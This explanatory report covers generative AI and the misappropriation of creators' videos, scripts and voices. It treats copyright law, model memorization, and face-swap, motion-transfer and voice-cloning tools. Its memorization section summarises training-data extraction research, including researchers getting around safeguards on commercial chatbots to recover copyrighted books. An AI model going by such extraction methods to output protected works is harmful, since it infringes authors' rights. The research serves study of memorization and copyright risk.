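# Generative AI and the Misappropriation of Creators' Work

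## What AI misappropriation is and how a case is judged

Misappropriation means taking another person's work, face or voice without permission, whether or not the law forbids it. AI misappropriation is doing this with generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. On video platforms, it ranges from lightly disguised copies of a whole film to new videos that merely resemble an old one. In the United States, some of these uses are clearly illegal and some are clearly allowed, but the legality of many others depends on details that a viewer cannot see in the finished video.

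Suppose a creator posts a 12-minute documentary and later finds three similar videos. Copy A is her own footage, but a video tool has replaced the presenter with someone else. Copy B uses none of her footage. Its uploader (the person or channel that posts a disputed video) had a language model paraphrase her script, and a clone of her narrator's voice reads the result over new AI-generated pictures. Copy C is a new video on the same facts in the same visual style. The law treats these three videos very differently, though she may well feel robbed by all of them.

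### What the tools do

A generative model is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), illustrates this with the function ax + b. If a is 2 and b is 5, an input of 10 gives 25. If the parameters are changed to 4 and 7, the same input gives 47. Modern models have billions of parameters, called weights, and can perform tasks as complex as turning a sentence into a video clip.

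Training sets the model's weights. They start out random, so the first results are nonsense. The toolmaker (the company that builds or runs the model) feeds in examples, measures how far each result is from the right one, and slightly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, repeating this many times. For a language model, the right result is the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the text. The model assigns a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) to each possible next token xₜ, given the tokens before it, and training raises the probability of the one the author wrote. Given "Twinkle twinkle", a trained model will most likely continue with "little star".

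Many image models work by diffusion instead. The toolmaker adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains the model to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and a caption, then subtracts the noise the model predicts. A toolmaker or a hobbyist can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small collection, such as one artist's pictures.

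People use a model after it has been trained, and using it normally doesn't change its weights. The user describes what they want in a prompt, and the tool returns an output. The prompt can be as short as "cartoon spaceship", an example in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). The same prompt often gives a different output each time, although some tools let the user fix a starting number, called the seed, to get nearly the same picture again. Failing to reproduce a disputed video with a suspected prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt wasn't used.

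Many tools let users prompt with an image, a recording, a video or a document as well as with words. Material supplied this way is called a reference input. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tells users that a picture in the prompt can influence the output's composition, style and colors.

Someone else's work can reach an output in two ways. It can come from the model's weights, because a model sometimes stores a training example so closely that it can produce a near copy (memorization), or the user can supply it. The U.S. Copyright Office reasons that when a model produces a near copy of something nobody supplied, the expression must exist in some form in the weights. Copies A and B were made the second way. Their uploaders supplied the footage, the script and a sample of the voice, so the models did not need to have been trained on the documentary. Copy C may have needed no reference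 input, or even no AI.

### Four different complaints

People who find copies of their work tend to call them stolen. The word covers at least four kinds of complaint, which belong to different people and have different remedies.

Copyright infringement is the most familiar legal claim. The Supreme Court requires a claimant to show ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original elements of the work. The statute *Subject matter of copyright*, published by govinfo, covers original works in fixed form and lists literary works, musical works, motion pictures and sound recordings separately. A documentary can therefore involve several copyrights, and the person who posted it may not own them all.

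Copyright covers the particular words, images and sounds an author uses to express an idea or fact, but not the idea or fact itself, which anyone is free to use. Lawyers call this the idea-expression distinction.

Trial judges in the federal courts of the western United States may instruct jurors that copyright protects an author's expression of ideas and facts but not the ideas and facts themselves, using the Ninth Circuit's model instruction *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*. Months of research into a story give a creator no ownership of the facts. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court rejected the theory that "sweat of the brow" could earn a copyright. Christophe Haubursin, a journalist who made videos at Vox for eight years, heard the same thing when he took copies of his own work to a copyright lawyer, according to Video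 Highlight's summary of *They stole my work. I tried to find them*.

Style is also mostly free to copy. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) that copyright does not protect style as a separate element of a work. But the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, whom the Office cites, argues that some of what people call style is copyrightable some of the time, and a request for a video "in the style of" someone can produce protected parts of a particular work. Copy C is therefore probably lawful, but calling it a style exercise does not settle the matter. A court would still consider substantial similarity (whether the uploader took enough protected expression) and fair use (the rule that permits some unlicensed uses).

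Plagiarism means using someone's work without credit, and it only partly overlaps with copyright infringement. Posting a whole documentary without permission but under its maker's name is infringement, not plagiarism. Taking the documentary's research and rewriting every sentence without credit is plagiarism, though it may not be infringement. US law gives most authors no general right to credit. The Directors Guild of America has asked the Copyright Office for one, to cover directors whose names are removed from their work or attached to work that is not theirs. For now, the penalty for plagiarism is mostly reputational. Harris Brewis, who runs the YouTube channel HBomberGuy, released a four-hour video accusing four channels of copying authors, journalists and other YouTubers. It had passed 3 million views when Passionfruit published *YouTube Plagiarists Finally Get Their Reckoning in Latest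 Viral Video*.

A digital replica is a realistic computer-made imitation of a real person's face or voice. It does not infringe copyright on its own, because a person's identity is not a work of authorship. In April 2023, the song "Heart on My Sleeve" drew more than fifteen million views on social media with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd, neither of whom knew of it before its release. Protection against such replicas comes largely from state privacy and publicity laws. The U.S. Copyright Office found these laws inadequate in 2024 and urged Congress to create a federal right.

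The claim over a replica belongs to the person imitated. In Copy B that is the narrator, even if the creator owns the whole recording. The presenter in Copy A can object that someone erased her, but she has no replica to complain about because her face is gone.

The last complaint is that a toolmaker copied works to train a model, whether or not any output resembles them. Assembling a training set means downloading, converting and storing works, which the U.S. Copyright Office says "clearly" implicates the right of reproduction. The dispute is over whether the copying is fair use. This is also a copyright claim, but it concerns a different act by a different party. The documentary maker could have such a claim against a company whose tools none of the three uploaders used, even if there is no such claim against the company whose tool made Copy A.

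### From reuploads to re-rendering

Copying on video platforms is much older than generative AI. Haubursin says people have been downloading his videos and reuploading them for their own gain for nearly a decade. He also found whole videos remade in Arabic with the same structure, and a channel called What's Buzzing that worked mainly from Vox's catalog. The channel lifted interviews and animations, and its videos sometimes drew more views than the originals, though on closer inspection he found that some differed in substance. A reupload takes almost no effort but is easy to recognize, while a shot-for-shot remake takes much more work. AI tools can produce something like a remake with little more effort than a reupload.

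Remix culture grew up alongside the reuploads, and it makes it harder to treat all copying as theft. People cut, dub, parody and comment on each other's videos, and Haubursin acknowledges that the internet was built on copying and remixing. Creators are often the accused in copyright disputes, and some respond by publishing videos that recount their experiences and contest the claims against them. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines this practice.

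By 2023, the techniques used to make Copy B were ordinary subjects for YouTube tutorials. In *A Preliminary Exploration of YouTubers' Use of Generative-AI in Content Creation*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) coded 68 how-to videos from January to October 2023. About 58% showed AI tools generating new material, 40% showed them enhancing or altering existing content, and 31% showed them writing, which included summarizing and rephrasing text. The tools included paraphrasers and text-to-speech programs. The sample is small, and its search terms selected for videos about AI, so the percentages can't be generalized to YouTube as a whole. The tools themselves are legitimate, and they cut costs and let people without a studio or a trained voice make videos.

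The newest form of misappropriation is re-rendering entire videos. The Beijing newspaper 新京报, in *多位欧美创作者原创视频遭AI篡改，被用于产品推广和诈骗* (2026), summarizes a BBC investigation of "reskinning", in which accounts copy a creator's video frame by frame and replace the person in it. Sophie Lloyd, a British guitarist, found her performances under the name of another guitarist, Mila Vasari. The investigation found no evidence that Vasari exists. At least three of the Vasari videos had Lloyd's music, movements and even facial expressions, which makes them a real example of Copy A from the thought experiment.

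The volume of AI-generated content is a separate problem from misappropriation. 404 Media's *AI Generated Boring History Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes a homepage full of channels with names like Sleepless Historian, most of whose videos run past three hours. Such channels may well take viewers from a human documentary maker, but they misappropriate work only if they took somebody's script, footage or voice.

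### The parties and what they want

Some creators want copies of their work removed, some want payment or credit, and many want to stop spending their time searching for copies. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Journalist accuses Google of copyright theft*, a journalist named McGibbon complained that YouTube's process took at least seven days. He argued that the platform should ask permission before using copyrighted work, so that creators do not have to look for breaches.

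Uploaders mostly want views for little effort. One uploader Haubursin interviewed runs six channels and can finish a clip in about ten minutes. The uploader who turned a Norwegian dancer into an AI rabbit was also promoting a course on earning money from AI content. But uploaders also include parodists, translators and commentators, who have a real interest in being free to use others' work without asking first.

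Platforms want to keep both viewers and creators, but these goals can conflict. Constantin (2026) reported in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion combined views and began testing viewer surveys to flag "AI slop", or low-effort machine-made video. Human creators who never appear on camera said the crackdown penalized them too. A rule against videos that look automated is a poor test for copying because it could penalize an honest narrator and miss a well-made Copy A.

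Toolmakers want to train on a great deal of material without negotiating for each piece, and they do not want to be held responsible for what users put into their tools. They may be unable in practice to license the volume and variety of works that the strongest systems need. OpenAI describes memorization as rare and unintended, "a bug, not a feature". Google told the Copyright Office that a law protecting style "would inevitably inhibit creativity", and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, made a similar argument. Artists reply that human imitators at least worked slowly. The Authors Guild wants some way to stop others from exploiting an author's recognizable style without permission.

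Film studios have interests on both sides. They own valuable copyrights, yet their trade association, the Motion Picture Association, told the Office that the law grants no exclusive rights over artistic style. Studios also hire the people whom digital replicas could replace. In December 2023, after a months-long strike, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA ratified an agreement with the producers that sets terms of consent and pay for these replicas.

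### The questions, in order

A court, a platform reviewer and a creator deciding what to do all have to answer roughly the same questions when they judge a case. The questions are best answered in order, because a mistake about what the uploader took makes every later answer unreliable.

1. What exactly did the uploader take? Footage, wording, facts, style, a face and a voice each need a separate answer, because facts and style alone can make two videos feel identical.
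2. How did the uploader make the copy? The material may have gone in as a reference input, come out of the model's weights, or passed through no model at all.
3. Can the claimant show it? The maker of Copy C may have worked from the same public sources without ever seeing the documentary.
4. Whose complaint is it? The creator, the narrator and a studio that paid for the film may each hold a different right, or none.
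5. Does the law forbid it? For the work, this turns on protected expression, substantial similarity and fair use; for a face or voice, mainly on state law. A complaint purely about credit usually drops out here, though the audience may still care.
6. Who has to answer for it? The uploader is the obvious candidate and often the hardest to find. Whether the platform or the toolmaker shares the responsibility is a separate inquiry.
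7. What is worth doing? The choices are a complaint to the platform, a lawsuit, an offer of a license, or nothing. An unlawful copy with two hundred views may not repay an afternoon's work, while a lawful one with millions may still justify a public request for credit.

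## How models reproduce work they were trained on

A generative model sometimes produces a near copy of a work that the user never supplied. Models memorize only a small share of their training examples this way, but they reproduce a few famous works almost completely. Image models and language models produce these copies in different ways.

### How generation can end in a copy

Training a diffusion model starts with a picture, x, and a random choice of how much noise to mix into it. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, write the noisy picture as

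x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where ε is the noise and aₜ falls from 1 (the clean picture) to 0 (pure noise) as the step number t rises. At aₜ = 0.81 the mixture is 0.9 times the picture plus about 0.44 times the noise, so the subject is still easy to make out. At aₜ = 0.01 almost nothing of it is visible. The error that training shrinks is the squared difference between ε and the model's estimate of it.

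When a tool makes a new picture, it removes the predicted noise gradually, often over a few dozen steps. In the process that *Finding DoRI* (2025) describes, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, which feeds into every estimate. Many tools strengthen the prompt's effect by making two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerating the difference:

estimate = ε(no prompt) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

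The number w is the guidance scale. At 1, the prompt has its ordinary effect, and at 10 the tool multiplies that effect tenfold.

Many pictures fit the prompt "a dog on a beach", and the starting noise largely determines which dog appears. But if the training set paired one unusual caption with the same photograph hundreds of times, the lowest-error estimate for that caption leads back to that photograph, and almost any starting noise will produce it.

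A language model reaches a copy one token at a time. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(passage) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, it will reproduce the passage exactly only about 0.5% of the time, but at 99% per token it will do so about 60% of the time. New writing almost never has such high probabilities for so long, because most sentences could reasonably continue in several ways. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence that the passage was in the training data.

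### Why some works are memorized and most are not

Repetition in the training data is the best-documented cause of reproduction. Each time an example recurs in training, it moves the weights in the same direction. Nasr and colleagues recovered pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, and most of those pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. The duplicates made up only about one in a million of the training examples. As a threshold, 100 is probably too high, because the researchers deliberately searched among heavily duplicated pictures.

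Captions affect copying about as much as the pictures do. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, found that models trained without text often didn't copy at all, while copying was common in models trained with captions. A workshop version of the work, Somepalli's *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models* (2023), reports that repeating a picture together with its caption increased memorization, while repeating the picture alone did not and sometimes reduced it. A model can learn to associate a repeated caption with a particular picture and reproduce it when prompted with similar words. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) gives the example of prompts containing "canvas wall art print", which reproduced one specific sofa from the training data.

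Models may also reproduce distinctive examples that occur only once in the training data. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract 500 of the most unusual pictures in the training set of Imagen, an unreleased Google model, and recovered 3. The same method recovered none of 10,000 unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion. A plausible explanation for the memorization is that general patterns help little with a picture unlike any other, so the model can lower its error only by storing the picture itself. Imagen also had more than twice as many parameters as Stable Diffusion, and Google trained it for longer on fewer pictures.

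### Near copies of pictures

An earlier paper from Somepalli's group, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), gave one of the first estimates of how often copies occur. The researchers generated images from 9,000 captions in Stable Diffusion's training data and looked for the closest training picture to each. About 1.88% of the outputs were close matches. They searched only part of the training set, so they may have missed some copies. However, copying may be less common in ordinary use, because users don't normally type captions from the training data.

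Nasr, Carlini and colleagues set a stricter standard. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures and generated 500 images from each, or 175 million in all. A memorized picture should appear repeatedly from different starting noise, so they looked for groups of at least ten nearly identical images among each 500. When they compared these candidates with the training pictures, they found 94 near copies by pixel distance. Inspection by eye raised the total to 109, or roughly one for every 3,200 captions. More than half showed a recognizable person, and most of the others were products, logos or posters.

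Imagen reproduced 23 training images from just 1,000 captions. The researchers concluded that it memorized more than Stable Diffusion. That is probably right, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the Imagen test used only the most duplicated captions.

Memorized pictures rarely match the originals pixel for pixel, so later studies use a copy-detection score called SSCD. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) defines it as the similarity between an output and its nearest training image. Two identical images score 1. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tested one version of Stable Diffusion on prompts already known to trigger copies. The average score was 0.875 when the model reproduced the whole picture and 0.776 when it kept the picture's template but varied some of the details. Both 2026 studies tested versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, so their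 scores help explain how memorization works but don't measure it in current commercial tools.

### Whole books

Text is easier to check because it can be compared word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%.

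Most models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Passages that could be extracted from it covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, effectively all of *1984* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. For models of similar size from two other companies, coverage of *The Alchemist* was only about 4% and 6%. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, stayed below 0.4% in the models the researchers compared.

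As a check, the researchers also ran the test on books published after Llama's training and found only copyright notices and popular quotations. The seven largest models all reproduced the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing lines that many websites repeat. A model can learn a famous passage from such websites even if its developer never used the book.

Averages hide these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. OpenAI's description of memorization as rare may well be accurate for training data as a whole, but the owner of a particular book can learn very little from it. Cooper and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 70B write out *Harry Potter* continuously, starting from the book's first few words. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the real text, where 1 is a perfect match.

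Exact matching can miss copies that a reader would recognize at once. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes produce near-verbatim versions of works that researchers can't extract word for word. Further training can increase copying. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), small models that reproduced almost nothing at first repeated passages nearly perfectly after being fine-tuned on them.

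Commercial chatbots have safeguards that freely downloadable models lack, but those safeguards didn't always prevent copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the book's order. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two.

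Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. These results were unusual. Most of the researchers' attempts recovered 10% or less of a book, even though they had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, which was too recent to be in any of the models' training data. The percentages can't be used to rank the four products, because the researchers used different settings for each. Whether such a model is itself legally a copy is a separate question from what it outputs.

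### Short clips and remembered movement

A video model can memorize how something moves as well as how it looks. *Frame by Familiar Frame* (Rahman, Perera and Patel, 2024) examined four early models trained on UCF-101, a small collection of action clips. The models' outputs scored between 0.59 and 0.74 for similarity to the training clips, on a scale where an identical video scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0.08. Most of the outputs came from the developers' project websites, so they may not have been typical. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model the first frame of a video and asked it to continue. The model did worse when they flipped or cropped that frame, which suggests that it was partly replaying movement from its training clips.

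In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended this work to models that make video from text. They counted content as memorized if even one frame reproduced a training frame or picture. To check for copied movement, they compared how pixels shift from frame to frame, leaving out still shots and simple camera pans. Using 500 prompts chosen as likely to trigger copies, they recovered training videos from every model they tested. Some models also reproduced still pictures, because developers often build video models on top of image models.

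*VMDT* (2025), a newer and broader test that covers both open and commercial models, found much less memorization than Chen and colleagues did. It reports no verbatim memorization and lower similarity scores than for image models. The clearest trace of training data it found was part of a watermark in some clips from VideoCrafter2, whose training videos all had watermarks. The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues looked for the worst cases.

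*VidLeaks* (2026) measures a less direct sign of training, which is how much a model's outputs vary when a prompt is repeated. They varied less if the matching video had been in the training data. This could help show what a toolmaker trained on, but outputs can resemble each other without being copies of a training video. None of these experiments recovered a long edited film with its narration.

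### Characters and styles

A near copy reproduces one particular work, but a model can also put a recognizable character into a scene that no artist drew, so there may be no single original to find. Nasr and colleagues made the same distinction when Stable Diffusion generated an entirely recognizable picture of Barack Obama. They didn't count the picture as memorized because it wasn't close to any training image.

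Users can get a copyrighted character from a model without naming it. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 popular characters on five image models and one video model. In the main tests, about 60% of the characters appeared when the prompt contained the name, and about 48% when it contained only a 60-word description. Five keywords that often accompany a character's name in web captions worked almost as well as the full description, and the two-word prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. The percentages are approximate because another AI model, with an accuracy of 82.5%, judged whether each character was recognizable. A recognizable character also does not necessarily infringe copyright.

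Models can also reproduce characters without training on official artwork. CommonCanvas-XL-C, an image model, was trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licenses, which let people reuse a work on stated terms. It still produces recognizable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man, according to *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026). It probably learned them from photographs of costumes, toys and murals. A character in a disputed video is therefore poor evidence that anyone copied a particular film or drawing. Researchers now also test for celebrities and company logos, which are among the 201 subjects covered in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026).

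Similarly, much of the text that Ahmed and colleagues got from language models didn't match the books closely enough to count, but it often reused their plots, themes and character names.

A model can also reproduce an artist's style without copying a particular picture. If captions link the artist's name to many different pictures, the model learns what those pictures share, such as colors, brushwork and framing, and putting the name in a prompt brings those features back. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* treats this reproduction of style separately from the copying of content. However, if the name occurs mostly beside one famous image, a request for the style may return something close to that image.

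Naming an artist in a prompt works best when the artist has many captioned pictures online. The name of a documentary maker with a modest following probably has little effect, so an uploader who wants her look would do better to describe its muted colors, paper cut-outs, and slow zooms over maps. Copy C could have come from a prompt like that. The finished video would not show whether her documentary was among the millions of examples used to train the model.

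### What extraction rates leave out

It is tempting to read the results above as the odds that an ordinary user will receive a copy. Those odds depend on two things:

chance of a copy = sum over all prompts of (how often people use the prompt × how often it returns a copy)

Extraction experiments measure how often selected prompts return a copy, not how often people use those prompts. Cooper and colleagues' threshold of 0.1% means one success in a thousand tries when the prompt is the preceding 50 tokens of the book. Ahmed and colleagues needed 480 requests to continue and about $120 to extract *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far more than the price of the paperback. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that earlier experiments on image models relied on aids including known captions, access to the training data and large-scale filtering.

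The same experiments can also miss copies, because researchers check a limited number of works, set strict thresholds and may not find the most effective prompt. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, the extractable share of the novel rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. The rate of copying in ordinary use can therefore be higher or lower than the extraction rate.

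In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave chatbots 3,696 everyday writing tasks and searched a large snapshot of the web for matching text. Depending on the model, about 7% to 15% of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that already existed online. They found similar rates in more than 70,000 real conversations with older models.

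Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and many such strings are stock phrases. Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters. Explanatory texts overlapped at least three times as much as creative ones, which is relevant to anyone who generates scripts for educational videos.

People's writing overlapped less. The typical human-written short story or explanation contained no match of 50 characters. Human movie reviews were an exception. The typical review had no match, but a few reviewers had plagiarized so much that the average overlap exceeded 7%. The web snapshot ended in March 2022, so the researchers would have missed text copied from newer sources. The image and video experiments provide no equivalent figure because researchers chose the prompts.

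### Why Copies A and B don't depend on memorization

A model is unlikely to memorize the documentary in the running example. The film may appear in a training set once, or not at all, while the works that models reproduce almost in full are among the most copied in the world. Even if a model had stored a few of the film's frames, 12 minutes of matching shots in the same order would be far more than anything the video experiments recovered.

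Copies A and B don't depend on a model reproducing work it was trained on, because their uploaders supplied the material. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) notes that existing detection methods deal almost exclusively with copying through training, usually by comparing still images with a training set. Such a method could rule out this kind of copying by the model behind Copy A without establishing whether the video is a copy. It is better to compare the disputed video with the original.

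Memorization could still affect the new pictures that accompany Copy B's narration. If the script mentions a famous event, a model asked to illustrate it might produce a near copy of a news photograph that thousands of websites have reproduced. The photograph's owner, not the documentary maker, would have the complaint about that picture, even if the documentary maker had paid to use the same photograph.

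## How tools turn a supplied video, image or text into a new version

When an uploader gives a tool someone else's work as a reference, the method determines which parts the tool keeps and which it replaces. Swapping a face in a video can leave nearly every frame recognizable, while paraphrasing a script may leave little of the original beyond its facts and their order.

### Starting from one picture

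Image-to-image generation starts from the supplied picture with some noise mixed in, whereas ordinary image generation starts from pure noise. In both cases, the tool removes the noise step by step while following a description. If only a little noise is added, the new picture will keep the outlines and most of the colors of the original, but if a lot is added, the model has to generate almost everything.

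Some methods keep the layout while changing more of the surface. *Diffusion-Based Conditional Image Editing through Optimized Inference with Guidance* (2024) describes a method that starts from noise calculated from the picture rather than random noise. The tool gets this noise by running the model's steps backward from the picture. Running them forward again with the old description would return roughly the same picture, so using a new description changes the subject but keeps much of the layout. The method in *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation* (2022) copies the model's internal representation of the guide picture into the new one, and it can turn sketches and animation frames into realistic images. The usual sign of either method is a matching composition, with the same shapes in the same places.

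Image-to-video generation makes a still picture move. Alibaba's *Wan-Animate* (2025) explains how this works in Wan, a video model that anyone can download. The tool puts the supplied picture in the first frame and leaves the later frames blank. A mask marks each frame with 1 if the model should preserve it or 0 if the model should generate it. A still from the documentary could therefore be turned into a shot that opens with a close match to the filmmaker's own frame and continues with movement she never filmed.

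### Motion transfer

Motion transfer makes a new video that keeps the movement and camera work of an old one but changes who or what appears. Higgsfield, which runs a video-generation platform, launched a tool for this called Genjutsu around the start of September 2026. Its Motion Transfer function also keeps the clip's timing and rebuilds everything else from the user's reference pictures. Its Object Swap function changes one chosen element, such as a person, an outfit or a product, and leaves the rest of the shot unchanged.

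The user uploads a clip of 4 to 30 seconds and up to 30 reference pictures, and can add a written prompt. In September 2026, a 15-second result cost $2.00 at the lowest resolution and $7.20 at the highest. At those prices, converting a 12-minute documentary in 48 pieces would cost between $96 and about $346, not counting failed attempts. Higgsfield added a version in October that costs about a third as much. An uploader has to cut up a long video and join the results, which may leave a trace because clothing, lighting or a face can change slightly at the joins.

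Higgsfield markets Genjutsu to people who rework their own material, such as a marketer adapting an advertisement for another country or an influencer reusing one performance with several outfits. In Journal du Net's *Alex Mashrabov (Higgsfield)* (2026), the company's chief executive said commercial projects make up more than 70% of activity on its platform. But the same functions can rework a stranger's video. Angelo (2026) reported in *AI video startup Higgsfield launches tool to build custom AI influencers* that an October update made it easier to insert an invented character into existing footage.

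### How a tool extracts movement and camera work

Mashrabov describes Higgsfield's product as a layer on top of other companies' models. Published designs of comparable tools show how motion transfer can work, though Genjutsu may do it differently.

A tool can reduce a performer to a moving stick figure. In *Wan-Animate*, pose-detection software finds the performer's joints in each frame and draws a skeleton through them. The tool lines up the skeleton video with the noise it will turn into the new video, so the new performer's arm goes up where and when the original performer's did. The new performer's appearance comes from a separate picture.

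A skeleton doesn't capture facial expressions, so *Wan-Animate* also crops the face from each frame and compresses it to a short list of numbers. During training, the developers distorted the size and color of these faces to help the numbers capture the expression without the person's identity. Some other tools fit a three-dimensional body model instead of a skeleton. That model includes the original performer's build, which can carry over to the new character.

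Other signals describe the whole scene. The tool in *VACE* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) accepts several, including depth, pose, optical flow and rough sketches. A depth map records how far each point is from the camera. It keeps the shape of a room and the position of the furniture but discards color and texture. Optical flow records where each pixel moves between one frame and the next. The model fills in new surfaces that fit these signals, so the look of a scene can change while its layout stays the same.

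*OmniDirector* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) copies only the camera work from a supplied video. The software first finds the cuts, then estimates the camera's position and direction in every frame of each shot. It uses these estimates to render a video of an empty room whose walls, floor and ceiling are grids of lines, with white frames marking each cut. The grid video guides the model that generates the new video without showing it anything that appeared in the original.

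The geometry is simple. If a point lies X units to the side of the camera's line of sight and Z units ahead, its distance from the center of the picture is

distance = f · X / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. Liu and colleagues set f at 0.8 times the longer side of the frame, which is 1,536 for a frame 1,920 pixels wide. A grid corner one unit to the side and four units ahead appears 384 pixels from the center. If the camera moves one unit forward, the corner shifts to 512 pixels. A model that has trained on about a million such grid videos, each paired with the real video it came from, can produce a street or a forest that shifts in the same way.

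Newer tools can skip the stick figure. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Wan-Animate-2* that stick figures introduce detection errors and that compressing the movement loses subtle expressions and hand gestures, so their tool feeds the source video directly into the model. To save computation, it generates each moment of the new video using only the matching moment of the source, so the copy's timing follows the original's. Liu and colleagues warn that methods of this kind often let some of the original's appearance through, which would make a copy harder to hide.

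Matching frames can fail even when the performance is the same. Wang and colleagues' tool can show a performance from a new angle, chosen from 12 directions and 4 heights. *CamCloneMaster* (2025) can re-shoot the content of one video with the camera movement of another. *DisMo* (Ressler-Antal, Fundel and colleagues, 2025) transfers movement between very different kinds of subjects, so a rabbit can perform a dancer's routine.

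Timing is therefore the most durable trace. Two people filmed separately are very unlikely to turn, blink and gesture at the same instants for half a minute. A shared camera move is much weaker evidence. Zhang and Ping (2026), in *Did You Steal My Shot?*, observe that a simple prompt can produce an elaborate move such as a dolly zoom, in which the background stretches while the subject stays the same size. They also found that software comparing visual content often misses copied camera work, because everything in front of the camera has changed.

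### Replacing a person or a face

*Wan-Animate* can also put a new person into the original footage. The tool cuts the performer out of every frame, and the mask restricts the model to filling the blank area. The skeleton and facial signals control the new person's movements, and an extra component matches the scene's lighting. This is probably how someone would make Copy A. Its set, props, camera work and cuts all come from the documentary, but processing may alter the background slightly, so a search for identical pixels could miss the copy.

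A face swap changes less because it keeps the original body, clothes and gestures. In a guide comparing ways to create an AI influencer, Higgsfield describes face swapping as nearly instant but dependent on the quality of the source footage, with speech as a separate step. An uploader takes the documentary's footage by putting a new face on its presenter, but takes only her likeness by putting her face on other footage.

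Visible glitches used to reveal that many of these videos were made with AI. They are now an unreliable sign because, as *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) points out, individual frames may contain few of them. A video without visible glitches may still be a copy, and a glitch shows that someone used AI but doesn't identify whose work they used.

### Voices and scripts

Voice cloning usually starts with a short recording of the person's speech. Software converts the recording to a list of numbers that captures qualities such as pitch, timbre and accent. A text-to-speech model then uses those numbers to speak any text the user types. The clone reproduces the sound of the voice rather than a particular performance, so Copy B may contain no audio from the documentary.

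Voice conversion software takes a finished recording supplied by the user and changes who seems to be speaking, but keeps the words, pauses and emphasis. An uploader could use it to disguise a copied soundtrack. Comparing the voices in the two recordings would then reveal little, but the pauses would still line up.

To copy a video's script, an uploader can transcribe the video with speech-recognition software, ask a language model to paraphrase or translate the transcript, and have a synthetic voice read the result. If a documentary's narrator says, "The bridge collapsed at dawn, killing nine workers," the copy's narrator might say, "Nine workers died when the bridge fell at dawn." The copy keeps every fact, but a word-for-word search would match only short phrases.

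Researchers often measure shared wording with a score called ROUGE-L. It counts the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Here that is "the bridge at dawn", or four words. The score is twice that number divided by the combined length of the texts:

2 × 4 / (8 + 9) ≈ 0.47

Identical texts score 1. A translation into another language would score close to 0, even if it kept every point in the original order.

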